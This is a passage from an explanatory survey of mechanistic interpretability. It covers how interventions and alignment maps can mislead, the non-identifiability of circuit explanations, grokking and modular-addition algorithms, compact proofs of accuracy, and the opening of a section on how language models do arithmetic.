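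They then deleted both coordinates while the model added. Its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions instead left it at 99.12% on average, varying by about 0.13 points. The small extra loss might mean that the model uses these coordinates to some extent, and other components may have compensated for the deletion, as they did in the John and Mary circuit. But if these coordinates were the model's only record of the carry, deleting them should have made it get many of the sums that need a carry wrong.

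Sutter and colleagues found a stronger reason for doubt when they trained new maps to make the carry worth some number other than ten. With a value of 3, for instance, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 88. The maps were at least 96.6% accurate for every value from 1 to 9. Llama is unlikely to contain nine extra variables that change a sum by the wrong amount whenever there is a carry. The same kind of map could apparently connect the carry to almost any change in the answer, so its success with ten is weak evidence that the model makes that connection itself. Llama may still represent the carry elsewhere, or in a form that this map can't find.

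Plotting the two stretched coordinates can help distinguish a parasite feature from a genuine one. Sutter and colleagues moved the activations for randomly chosen prompts to points across this plane and recorded how the answers changed. For the carry, ordinary sums all lay in a middle region where the answer stayed the same, with carry and no-carry sums on opposite sides of that region along one diagonal. The regions where the answer rose or fell by ten lay along the perpendicular diagonal. Moving activations along the diagonal that separates carry from no-carry sums therefore did not change the answer.

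For real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, prompts with singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the plural region, so one direction could both separate the prompts and steer the output. A right angle between the separating and steering directions is a warning sign but doesn't define the problem, since two directions can be unrelated in the network without being perpendicular. The check is easiest when the map uses only two coordinates, because a variable spread over dozens can't be plotted on a single plane.

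## Whether the evidence can single out one mechanism

Patching a parasite feature is misleading because it changes the answer by a route the network doesn't use. Even if researchers removed every fault of that kind, two different mechanisms could still predict the same result in every experiment they run. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence can narrow it to one answer, or to a stated set of equivalent answers. Researchers can ask whether a mechanism is identifiable in the same sense.

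A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, might copy x₁ to a middle value, copy that value to the output, and ignore x₂. If the two inputs are equal in every test, a researcher sees only (0, 0) and (1, 1) and could conclude that the network copies x₂. This hypothesis gives the right output for both inputs. It also correctly predicts that intervening to set the middle value to 1 makes the output 1. Testing (1, 0) would reveal the mistake, because the hypothesis predicts 0 and the network outputs 1. Restricting the hypothesis to equal inputs makes its predictions correct, but it is still wrong about which input causes the output.

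### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. Even this function can be computed in several ways. One is to compute "a or b" and "a and b", then output 1 if only the first is true. Another is to compute "a but not b" and "b but not a", then output 1 if either is true.

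To find circuits, the researchers ran subsets of the neurons and connections as separate networks. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If activations of 1 and above count as "true", the neuron is an "or" gate, and if only 2 counts, it is an "and" gate. Either reading is acceptable if the later neurons fit it. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent readings, for a total of about 45,500.

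They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched each algorithm's variables. They found 159 ways of matching variables to neurons that had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

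These totals overstate the disagreement between explanations. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible even when they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and a network can contain spare copies of a mechanism, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads. They also required circuits only to give the right answers, a weaker test than causal scrubbing. The two algorithms that both scored 100% on IIA in one network are harder to dismiss, because IIA is the usual evidence that a network carries out a particular algorithm.

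### A map that does the work

Méloux and colleagues matched variables to whole neurons, but an alignment map that mixes activations allows many more matches. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that compares two pairs and answers yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither. The circuit computes d₁, which records whether the items in the first pair match, and d₂, the final answer, which it computes from all four inputs in one step. The output copies d₂ and nothing uses d₁, so d₁ is like the log file in the column program.

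Now re-express the two values as

b₁ = d₁

b₂ = 1 if d₁ = d₂, otherwise 0

This map is invertible, and b₂ turns out to record whether the second pair is equal. Take (0, 0, 1, 0) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source:

| | d₁, d₂ | b₁, b₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | No |
| Source | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | No |
| Base with b₁ from the source | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | Yes |

An algorithm that judges each pair and then compares the two judgements also predicts yes, and it correctly predicts the result of every other swap. But the circuit never compares the two judgements. The map changed d₂ when it translated b₁ and b₂ back. The circuit could even get d₂ from a table of 16 stored answers.

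### The any-network-any-algorithm theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a suitable map exists very generally. Take any algorithm that solves a task, and any network that meets five conditions. Some alignment map then makes the network match the algorithm under every interchange intervention. The conditions are:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
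- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable, in the right order, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for language models. They prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely meet the second condition, if one ignores rounding.

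The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Suppose, for example, that a network adds two-digit numbers, and the algorithm to be matched has a variable for the carry. The map re-expresses a layer so that every coordinate identifies the complete input. For 27 + 64, the carry coordinate and a spare coordinate might both be 2764, and for 18 + 11 both might be 1811. This is possible because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are not. Anyone can then work out the carry from the carry coordinate alone.

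Swapping the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 gives the pair (1811, 2764). No ordinary input produces such a mixture, so the map can translate it back into any unused activations that make the later layers output 81, the algorithm's answer for 27 + 64 without the carry. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. There are uncountably many of them and only countably many mixtures, so each mixture can have its own, which keeps the map invertible.

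The map is therefore a lookup table for swaps, and it supplies the effect of the carry whatever the network does inside. If a network that had memorised all 10,000 sums met the five conditions, it would match the column method as perfectly as one that carries, so IIA with unrestricted maps can't distinguish the two.

### Perfect scores in untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps, since a map may exist without anyone being able to find it. They replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search (DAS) with a reversible neural network, which can transform activations nonlinearly. When the task was to compare two pairs, rotations had matched the algorithm well in early layers and badly in the third. The nonlinear maps matched it almost perfectly in all three layers, and they scored over 80% even in a network with random weights.

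The next experiments used the John and Mary sentences and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The algorithm had one inner variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With flexible maps, IIA reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task and so aren't covered by the theorem. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout its training.

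For one algorithm in the task with two pairs, no map did much better than chance at matching the variable for the identity of the first object. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small. Geiger and colleagues cite these experiments as a sign that such maps are strikingly hard to learn, but they were hard to learn only for this algorithm.

### Rocks, walls and word processors

Philosophers had met a similar problem decades earlier. Hilary Putnam (in 1988) and John Searle (in 1992) argued that, on a naive account of computation, a physical system implements almost any program. Searle's best-known example was a wall that runs a word processor. In a simplified version of the argument, we call a rock's physical state A in the first minute, B in the second and A again in the third. On the naive account, the rock has then run a program that goes from A to B and back to A.

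The labels describe only what the rock did, not what it would have done if it had started in state B. David Chalmers replied that a system must have the right causal structure to implement a computation. On his account, a computational state has several components, each component corresponds to a part of the system, and the parts affect one another as the program requires. The rock's labels don't meet this standard.

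Causal abstraction is one way to make that standard precise, so Geiger and colleagues read the theorem as a stronger triviality argument. Its scope is narrower than Putnam's because the network must already solve the task, so no map turns a network that adds into one that plays chess. But the theorem doesn't limit which procedure the network can be mapped to, and interpretability researchers want to find that procedure. One could object on Chalmers's behalf that the theorem's coordinates aren't real parts, since each may depend on a whole layer, but the same objection could also apply to the variables DAS finds by rotation.

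Geiger and colleagues accept the conclusion. They would say that the circuit with d₁ and d₂ implements the comparison of two judgements in a minimal sense, because the map gives the correct answer to every what-if question about the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every implementation explains much, so something beyond causal matching has to separate good explanations from bad ones.

### Restricting the maps

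Allowing only rotations blocks the construction in the theorem. It also gives more believable results, since rotation scores in the largest Pythia model rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but admit that they can't support the intuition with an argument. A test that assumes linear encoding can't easily show that encoding is linear. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have contributed to the correct answers.

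A restriction, such as allowing only rotations, can also hide a real variable. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that store each symbol's identity in the direction of an activation vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's magnitude. A rotation can't separate the two. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable stored this way in a large pretrained language model, so rotations remain a sensible default for those models.

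Another proposal is to keep the simplest explanation. In the XOR networks, this did not narrow the candidates to one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. Simplicity is more useful against the theorem if it covers the map as well as the algorithm, because a short algorithm is not a simple explanation if its map stores an answer for every swap. But there is no agreed way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues note that the earlier debate about complex probes never settled the same question.

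### Testing on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues put most weight on generalisation. They imagine a child who judges whether two shapes are the same, judges whether two faces have the same expression, and then says whether the two judgements agree. If the child uses that procedure, it should also work when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. Likewise, a good account of a network should predict what the network does with inputs that weren't used to find the account. If the map between the network and the account relies on coordinates the network doesn't use, there is little reason to expect it to give the right values for new inputs.

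When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on the John and Mary sentences with one set of names and tested it with another, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was low, so the map failed to generalise to new names.

But passing is not enough, because the same kind of map had worked on new sentences with familiar names even in models with random weights. A flexible map is itself a trained network and can learn a rule that generalises, so success on new inputs may come from the map rather than the model. Researchers still need to compare the results with those from random networks, as they do for probes.

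Sometimes there are no new inputs left to test. Apart from small amounts of noise, the XOR network has only four possible inputs, and Méloux and colleagues used all of them. The input (1, 0) resolves the puzzle of the two equal inputs, but no further input can distinguish between explanations that already agree on every possible input.

### Neurons as the natural units

A stricter option is to allow no map and treat neurons as the variables. This fits what Sutter and colleagues call the privileged bases hypothesis, that networks encode separate pieces of information in separate neurons or groups of neurons. They consider most of the evidence for it indirect, such as the unusually large activations of some neurons, though Andrej Karpathy showed in 2015 that a single neuron in a language model can carry meaningful information.

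If the hypothesis holds widely, it gives researchers a reason independent of IIA to prefer neurons as units, and it removes the freedom that the theorem relies on. But some networks spread variables across neurons, including the one that DAS matched to the two-pairs algorithm. The explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted also already used neurons as units. Knowing what each neuron computes would rule out many of their readings, such as treating an "or" neuron as an "and", but two circuits made of well-understood neurons could still both produce the answer.

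### Judging explanations by their use

Uniqueness may not matter. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation might only need to predict behaviour or help control it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and other researchers recommend judging methods by their results on measurable tasks, chosen so that success would be progress toward a larger goal.

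Success on a measured task is enough when that task is the goal. If someone wants a model to refuse more often on a known set of prompts, any of several interventions may work. Joshi and colleagues object that the measured task usually stands in for something else. Two explanations might do equally well on the task but differ on the prompts that matter later, so success supports the larger goal only if it rules out the explanation that would fail on those prompts. They cite probes, built on sparse autoencoders, that stopped working when the data changed.

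Another option is to ask a smaller question. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models work in the same way without saying what that way is. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour. They then check whether a model's activations are more like those of its own variant or those of the other model. If the two models share a mechanism, neither should be consistently closer. The score is

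congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds, each with one comparison for each model, and s counts how often the model's own variant was closer. If the variant always wins, s = 2n and the score is 0. If it wins half the time, the score is 1.

Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers built by hand to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Some sorted the list and others counted duplicates. Average congruity was 0.43 between pairs of sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. On the John and Mary sentences, it was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier reports that the families use different circuits. But to make variants of these language models, Sun and Toneva altered components outside a circuit that others had already found. If several circuits fit the evidence,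 the choice among them could affect the score.

### Stating what the evidence leaves open

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state three things: the quantity they want to estimate, the interventions that define it, and the set of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. They call this set an equivalence class. For example, suppose an autoencoder turns activations x into latents r(x), and q turns the latents back into activations. For any invertible function a,

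q(r(x)) = q(a(a⁻¹(r(x))))

so another autoencoder with latents a⁻¹(r(x)) rebuilds x equally well. One version might have separate latents for speech and music, while the other blends them. Good reconstruction can't show which version has the meaningful latents. A penalty that favours sparse latents narrows the choice but doesn't guarantee a single answer.

How precisely the evidence must identify a mechanism depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model towards a concept may require identifying only the right group of coordinates, while editing one piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual coordinate.

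Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state their identification assumptions. None of the ten papers had a section for them, though six discussed them in part. Eight relied, fully or partly, on a measure such as faithfulness or an ablation effect to support a causal claim, without explaining why that measure singles out the proposed mechanism. In a second sample of 30 papers, they again found no dedicated section, and 19 to 26 papers relied on a measure in this way, depending on how strictly one resolves disagreements between the coders.

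The second sample is weak evidence. The coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, and a section on assumptions would normally be in the main text. They also often disagreed about what counts as disclosure, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The first sample drew on main texts, but Lin and Liu chose its ten papers deliberately and used a single coder, so it can't show how common the problem is.

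They ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. For the GPT-2 circuit that completes the John and Mary sentence, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every route to the answer and that patching activates no parallel route. Writing this down helps other researchers see which experiment could reduce the number of explanations that fit, though it doesn't reduce that number itself.

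### Can anyone check a counterfactual?

Joshi and colleagues doubt that researchers can verify most counterfactual claims about language models, such as the claim that a particular change to a model's activations would have made it refuse a prompt that got past its safeguards.

A researcher can give a network the same prompt again, whereas a doctor can't return a patient to the moment before they took a drug. Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question is to infer the background conditions from what happened, make the change and work out the result. In a network, the background conditions are the prompt, the weights and any random numbers used to choose words, all of which a researcher can record. Rerunning the prompt with altered activations then gives the counterfactual answer directly, apart from small rounding differences between runs.

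Joshi and colleagues treat the necessity of a component as another counterfactual, which asks whether removing it would have changed the output on this input. One rerun of the model answers that too, once the researcher has said what stays fixed. After removing a Name Mover head, for instance, the researcher can let the backup heads respond or hold them at their original values. These two choices answer different questions, and anyone with the model can check both answers.

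The difficulty arises again when the claim is about a concept. To test the claim "The model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", a researcher needs a map from "recognised as harmful" to the activations to change. Two maps that fit the evidence equally well could give different answers on the same prompt. The researcher can verify what each change does by rerunning the network, but this doesn't establish which change amounts to recognising harm.

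## Small networks that move from memorising to calculating

Researchers can more easily tell memory from mechanism when they can watch one replace the other. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tasks such as division modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. One network trained on half of the possible division problems and got nearly all of those right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues named this late jump grokking.

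On some tasks, the networks did not move from memorising to calculating. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they memorised the training problems but learned nothing that helped them solve the rest within 100,000 steps, even when they trained on 95% of all possible problems.

The best-understood case is addition modulo 113. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineers a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model soon fitted those pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%.

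### Adding by rotation

The network treats numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by adding angles. It does this at several frequencies, where the frequency k sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes:

1. Turn the inputs a and b into the angles A = 360° × ka/113 and B = 360° × kb/113, stored as their sines and cosines.
2. Combine them with the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
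3. Give every possible answer c, with angle C, the score cos(A + B − C). This is highest when C points in the same direction as A + B.
4. Add up the scores from all the frequencies and choose the highest total.

Take 60 + 70. The total is 130, so the answer modulo 113 is 17. With k = 14:

| | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 156.1° | −0.914 | 0.405 |
| 70 | 242.1° | −0.468 | −0.884 |
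| Combined | 398.2°, the same direction as 38.2° | 0.786 | 0.619 |

The combined cosine is (−0.914 × −0.468) − (0.405 × −0.884) = 0.786. The number 17 is also at 38.2°, so it gets the maximum score of 1. The network never has to subtract 113, because going past a full circle does that automatically.

With only one frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one. At k = 14, the number 25 is only 3.2° away from 17 and scores 0.998. At k = 35, the two are almost opposite, and 25 scores −0.990. Summed over both frequencies, 17 scores 2 and 25 scores about 0.01. Nanda and colleagues studied a network that used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

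### Evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's activations rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. This evidence was only suggestive, so they checked the steps. They expected ten directions in the MLP's activations to carry cos(A + B) and sin(A + B) for the five frequencies, and these functions accounted for 93 to 98% of the variation along those directions. The scores in step 3 accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

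They then intervened by removing frequencies from the logits. Removing any one of the five greatly increased the loss, which is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%. When they deleted only the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

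Each frequency contributes to the scores for all 12,769 sums, including the 8,939 or so that were not in the training data, whereas each cell of a lookup table would hold the answer to only one sum.

### Three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they looked for it in earlier versions of the network using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the waves at the five key frequencies remain in the logits, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums after removing those frequencies. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so removing five hardly affects them, and excluded loss stays low while the network relies on memory.

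| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

In the middle phase, the ordinary scores barely change for 8,000 epochs while the network gradually switches from memorising the training sums to calculating them. Test accuracy jumps later, when the network loses the memorised answers that were still interfering on new sums. Someone who saw only the network's answers would date the switch thousands of epochs too late.

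Excluded loss is better evidence than restricted loss. Restricted loss keeps only a few waves, which also smooths the outputs across different sums, much like the filter that raised a pure memoriser to 100% on this same task. An early fall in restricted loss could therefore come partly from this smoothing. Neither measure could have predicted the jump, because both depend on frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in the finished network.

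### Why the general solution wins

If the network already gets every training sum right, why does it change at all? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the general solution is cheaper. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so the quantity it minimises is

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½ × (sum of squared weights)

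where α sets the strength of the penalty. Larger weights produce larger logits and so more confident answers, which lowers the first term but raises the second. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Between two circuits that both fit the training data, weight decay favours the more efficient one.

A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so the total weight it needs grows with the training set, while the general circuit's stays the same. Suppose that, for equally confident answers, memorising needs 0.8 units of weight per sum and the general circuit needs 1,000 units in total. Memorising then needs less weight below 1,250 sums and more above, which makes 1,250 the critical dataset size. Grokking also requires that the network learn the general circuit more slowly than the memorising one, since otherwise it would not memorise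 first.

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on addition modulo 113:

- *The cost of memorising grows with the data, and the cost of the general circuit does not.* They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on enough real sums to produce almost purely trigonometric circuits. The weights needed for a given logit grew with the number of examples only in the first group.
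- *A network can go back to memorising.* They took networks that had learned all the sums and continued training them on a small subset. Below a certain size of subset, test accuracy collapsed to almost zero, although the networks already answered every sum in the subset correctly. They call this ungrokking.
- *The strength of weight decay does not affect where this happens.* The curves for different strengths almost coincided.
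- *Near the critical size, a network may end up with a mixture.* Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training sums, at least six finished with middling test accuracy, in one case 83%.

Ungrokking is the most convincing of these, because few people would have expected it without the theory, and it also occurred on other tasks. The mixed results are weaker evidence because the theory allows them but doesn't require them. Varma and colleagues also guess that many of those runs would have generalised fully with more training.

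The theory is also incomplete, because the network in Power and colleagues' division example grokked without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that some other feature of training has an effect similar to that of weight decay, which would explain why grokking usually takes longer with less weight decay.

Their paper also shows that a late drop in test loss doesn't prove that a network has found an algorithm. To show that their three ingredients were enough to produce grokking, they simulated it with two fixed lookup tables, one of which also contained the test answers. Training shifted weight from one table to the other, and the familiar late drop appeared. The conclusion that a network learned an algorithm for addition modulo 113 rests instead on what Nanda and colleagues found inside it.

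### The clock and the pizza

Other networks learn a different way to do the same sums. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the procedure above the "clock". They found a second procedure in transformers whose attention they had fixed to weight every position equally. They used addition modulo 59, but an ordinary clock face is enough to show how the second procedure works.

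The pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, as does the midpoint of 12 and 4, though closer to the centre. The midpoint of 7 and 9 lies towards 8, on the opposite side. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each total has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest to the midpoint, as if cutting the circle into slices.

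It fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 8. The weakness is visible in the scores:

clock score = cos(A + B − C)

pizza score = |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The extra factor shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of a circle. In one pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for only 32.8% of sums. The network made up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

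Both procedures arrange numbers in circles and produce waves, so neither feature distinguishes them. Zhong and colleagues instead tested whether the logit of the right answer depended on the difference between the inputs. For single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the logits and the clock formula for about 75%. They then varied how much of the normal attention a network kept. Networks that kept more tended to learn the clock instead of the pizza, and wider networks needed more attention to do so.

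The clock and the pizza aren't the only algorithms these networks can learn. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged their numbers in circles, and with two to four layers the share was 6 to 12%. Others used lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a more abstract algorithm that these varied circuits share.

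A mechanism can also look more complicated than it is. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained to *multiply* modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the researchers' choice of waves, which suited addition but not multiplication. The networks reorder the numbers so that multiplying becomes adding. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, and then they repeat. The numbers 6 and 5 are the third and fifth powers, so their product is the eighth, which is 2. This is correct, since 6 × 5 = 30 leaves 2 when divided by 7. With the numbers in this order, a few frequencies are again enough.

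### Two explanations of the same networks

The clock and pizza algorithms occur in different networks. A harder problem arose when two teams gave different explanations of the same kind of network, which was trained to combine shuffles of five objects. There are 120 such shuffles, and given any two, the network has to output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiplies the matrices. Mathematicians have long known matrices that combine exactly as the shuffles do. If ρ(a) is the matrix for shuffle a, each possible answer c gets the score

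tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

where tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest when c is the right answer. The clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. Two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in one network's logits, and keeping only that part reduced the test loss by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same design and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They concluded that each neuron checks a simple fact about the result, such as whether object 1 ends up in place 5. If the first shuffle moves object 1 to place 3, for example, the second must move whatever is in place 3 to place 5. The neuron gets one number from the first shuffle, depending on where object 1 goes, and the opposite number from the second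 if that shuffle then takes object 1 to place 5. The two numbers cancel and the neuron does not activate. Twenty-five such checks, one for each combination of object and place, identify the result.

Over 99% of neurons in their networks showed at least some of this pattern. Stander and colleagues also made several interventions, all of which came out as they expected. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated them on networks that add modulo 53. Those networks can't use this procedure, because 53 is prime and the numbers don't divide into the groups it needs. These are the average accuracies:

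| Intervention | Shuffles of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the components that read the first and second input | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's activations | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change also reduced the loss in both cases. Stander and colleagues had counted such a reduction as evidence for their account and against the rival one. The interventions could have refuted their account, but networks that work differently give the same results, so those results support it only weakly.

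Wu and colleagues found that the neurons fit the descriptions given by both Chughtai's team and Stander's. In four dimensions, five points can be evenly spaced on a sphere, and the matrix for each shuffle moves these points onto one another. The neurons use these points. This fits Chughtai's description because matrices move the points, and Stander's because many shuffles send a given point to the same place. Neither team had worked out how the neurons combine to give the answer. The new account also explains why networks learn one family of 4 × 4 matrices more often than another of the same size, which had been a puzzle. The first needs at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

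### What a compact proof requires

Wu and colleagues tested their account more strictly by turning it into a proof of the network's accuracy. The method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. This guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a false explanation can only weaken it. The verifier must also be faster than trying every input, since that would need no explanation.

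For the shuffling networks, it works like this:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which it prefers the right answer to any other. If the explanation is right, the margin is the same for every input, so one run is enough.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must get those right.

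If the ideal network prefers the right answer by 5 and the errors can shift the comparison by at most 3, the real network also answers correctly. If the errors could shift it by 6, the proof doesn't establish that the real network answers that input correctly, even if it does.

Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for trying all inputs. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. Inspection showed that many of those departed from the explanation, for instance because they lacked some of the required neurons. The verifier built on Stander's account guaranteed nothing for any network. That isn't strong evidence against the account, because a verifier can also fail when its assumptions about whatever an explanation leaves out are too pessimistic.

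Compact proofs also bear on the difference between memorising and calculating. A verifier would have to check every cell of the adding table, since any skipped cell could be wrong. For the column program, it would have to check only the digit sums and the carrying rule. A proof can therefore be much shorter than the list of cases only if the cases share some structure, which is close to what Friedman and Kitcher wanted from an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly values the method for testing accuracy and simplicity together.

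Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it, then copy what they attend to. Shorter proofs of the networks' accuracy tend to guarantee a lower accuracy.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
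| Check the network's separate paths | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The guarantee weakens because every network contains small irregularities that no explanation covers. If ten of them could each shift a logit by 1, the proof has to allow for a shift of 10, even if the shifts nearly always cancel. This build-up of worst-case errors grows with the number of components, and Gross and colleagues identify it as a key obstacle.

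### From small networks to large ones

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking in a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images. The model had to produce a picture of the answer to a sum, and it too combined waves using trigonometric identities. This extends the finding to another kind of network, but the task was still modular addition.

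Some researchers now use what they know about the algorithm to design networks. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) removes some of the freedom a transformer needs to memorise, to try to skip the memorising phase. This requires already knowing what the general solution looks like, and nobody knows that for most of what a language model does.

The sharp change from memorising to calculating may be the finding that carries over least to large models. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency to matter in large models too, but they point out that grokking depends on a gap between a way to memorise that is quick to learn but inefficient and a way to calculate that is slow to learn but efficient, with nothing in between. Predicting ordinary text draws on spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and the circuits for these differ in efficiency and speed of learning. With so many intermediate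 solutions, a large model could move from memory towards general rules without a sudden jump. Language models also use trigonometric features when they add, but a researcher can't list all their possible inputs or count on finding a single circuit for addition, as Nanda and colleagues could.

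## How language models add numbers and recall facts

Researchers have described addition in language models as a collection of heuristics, as a rotation of numbers around circles, and as a rough estimate combined with a small table of digit sums. These descriptions may be compatible.

### A collection of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had extra training on arithmetic. By patching activations from one problem into another, they found that Llama3-8B's arithmetic circuit includes the first MLP, plus a few attention heads and later MLPs that carry the numbers forward and promote the answer. When they replaced every other component's output with its average, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, averaged over the four arithmetic operations. Performance here means how close the right answer's logit comes to the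 highest logit, not the share of correct answers. The researchers used only problems that the model gets right.

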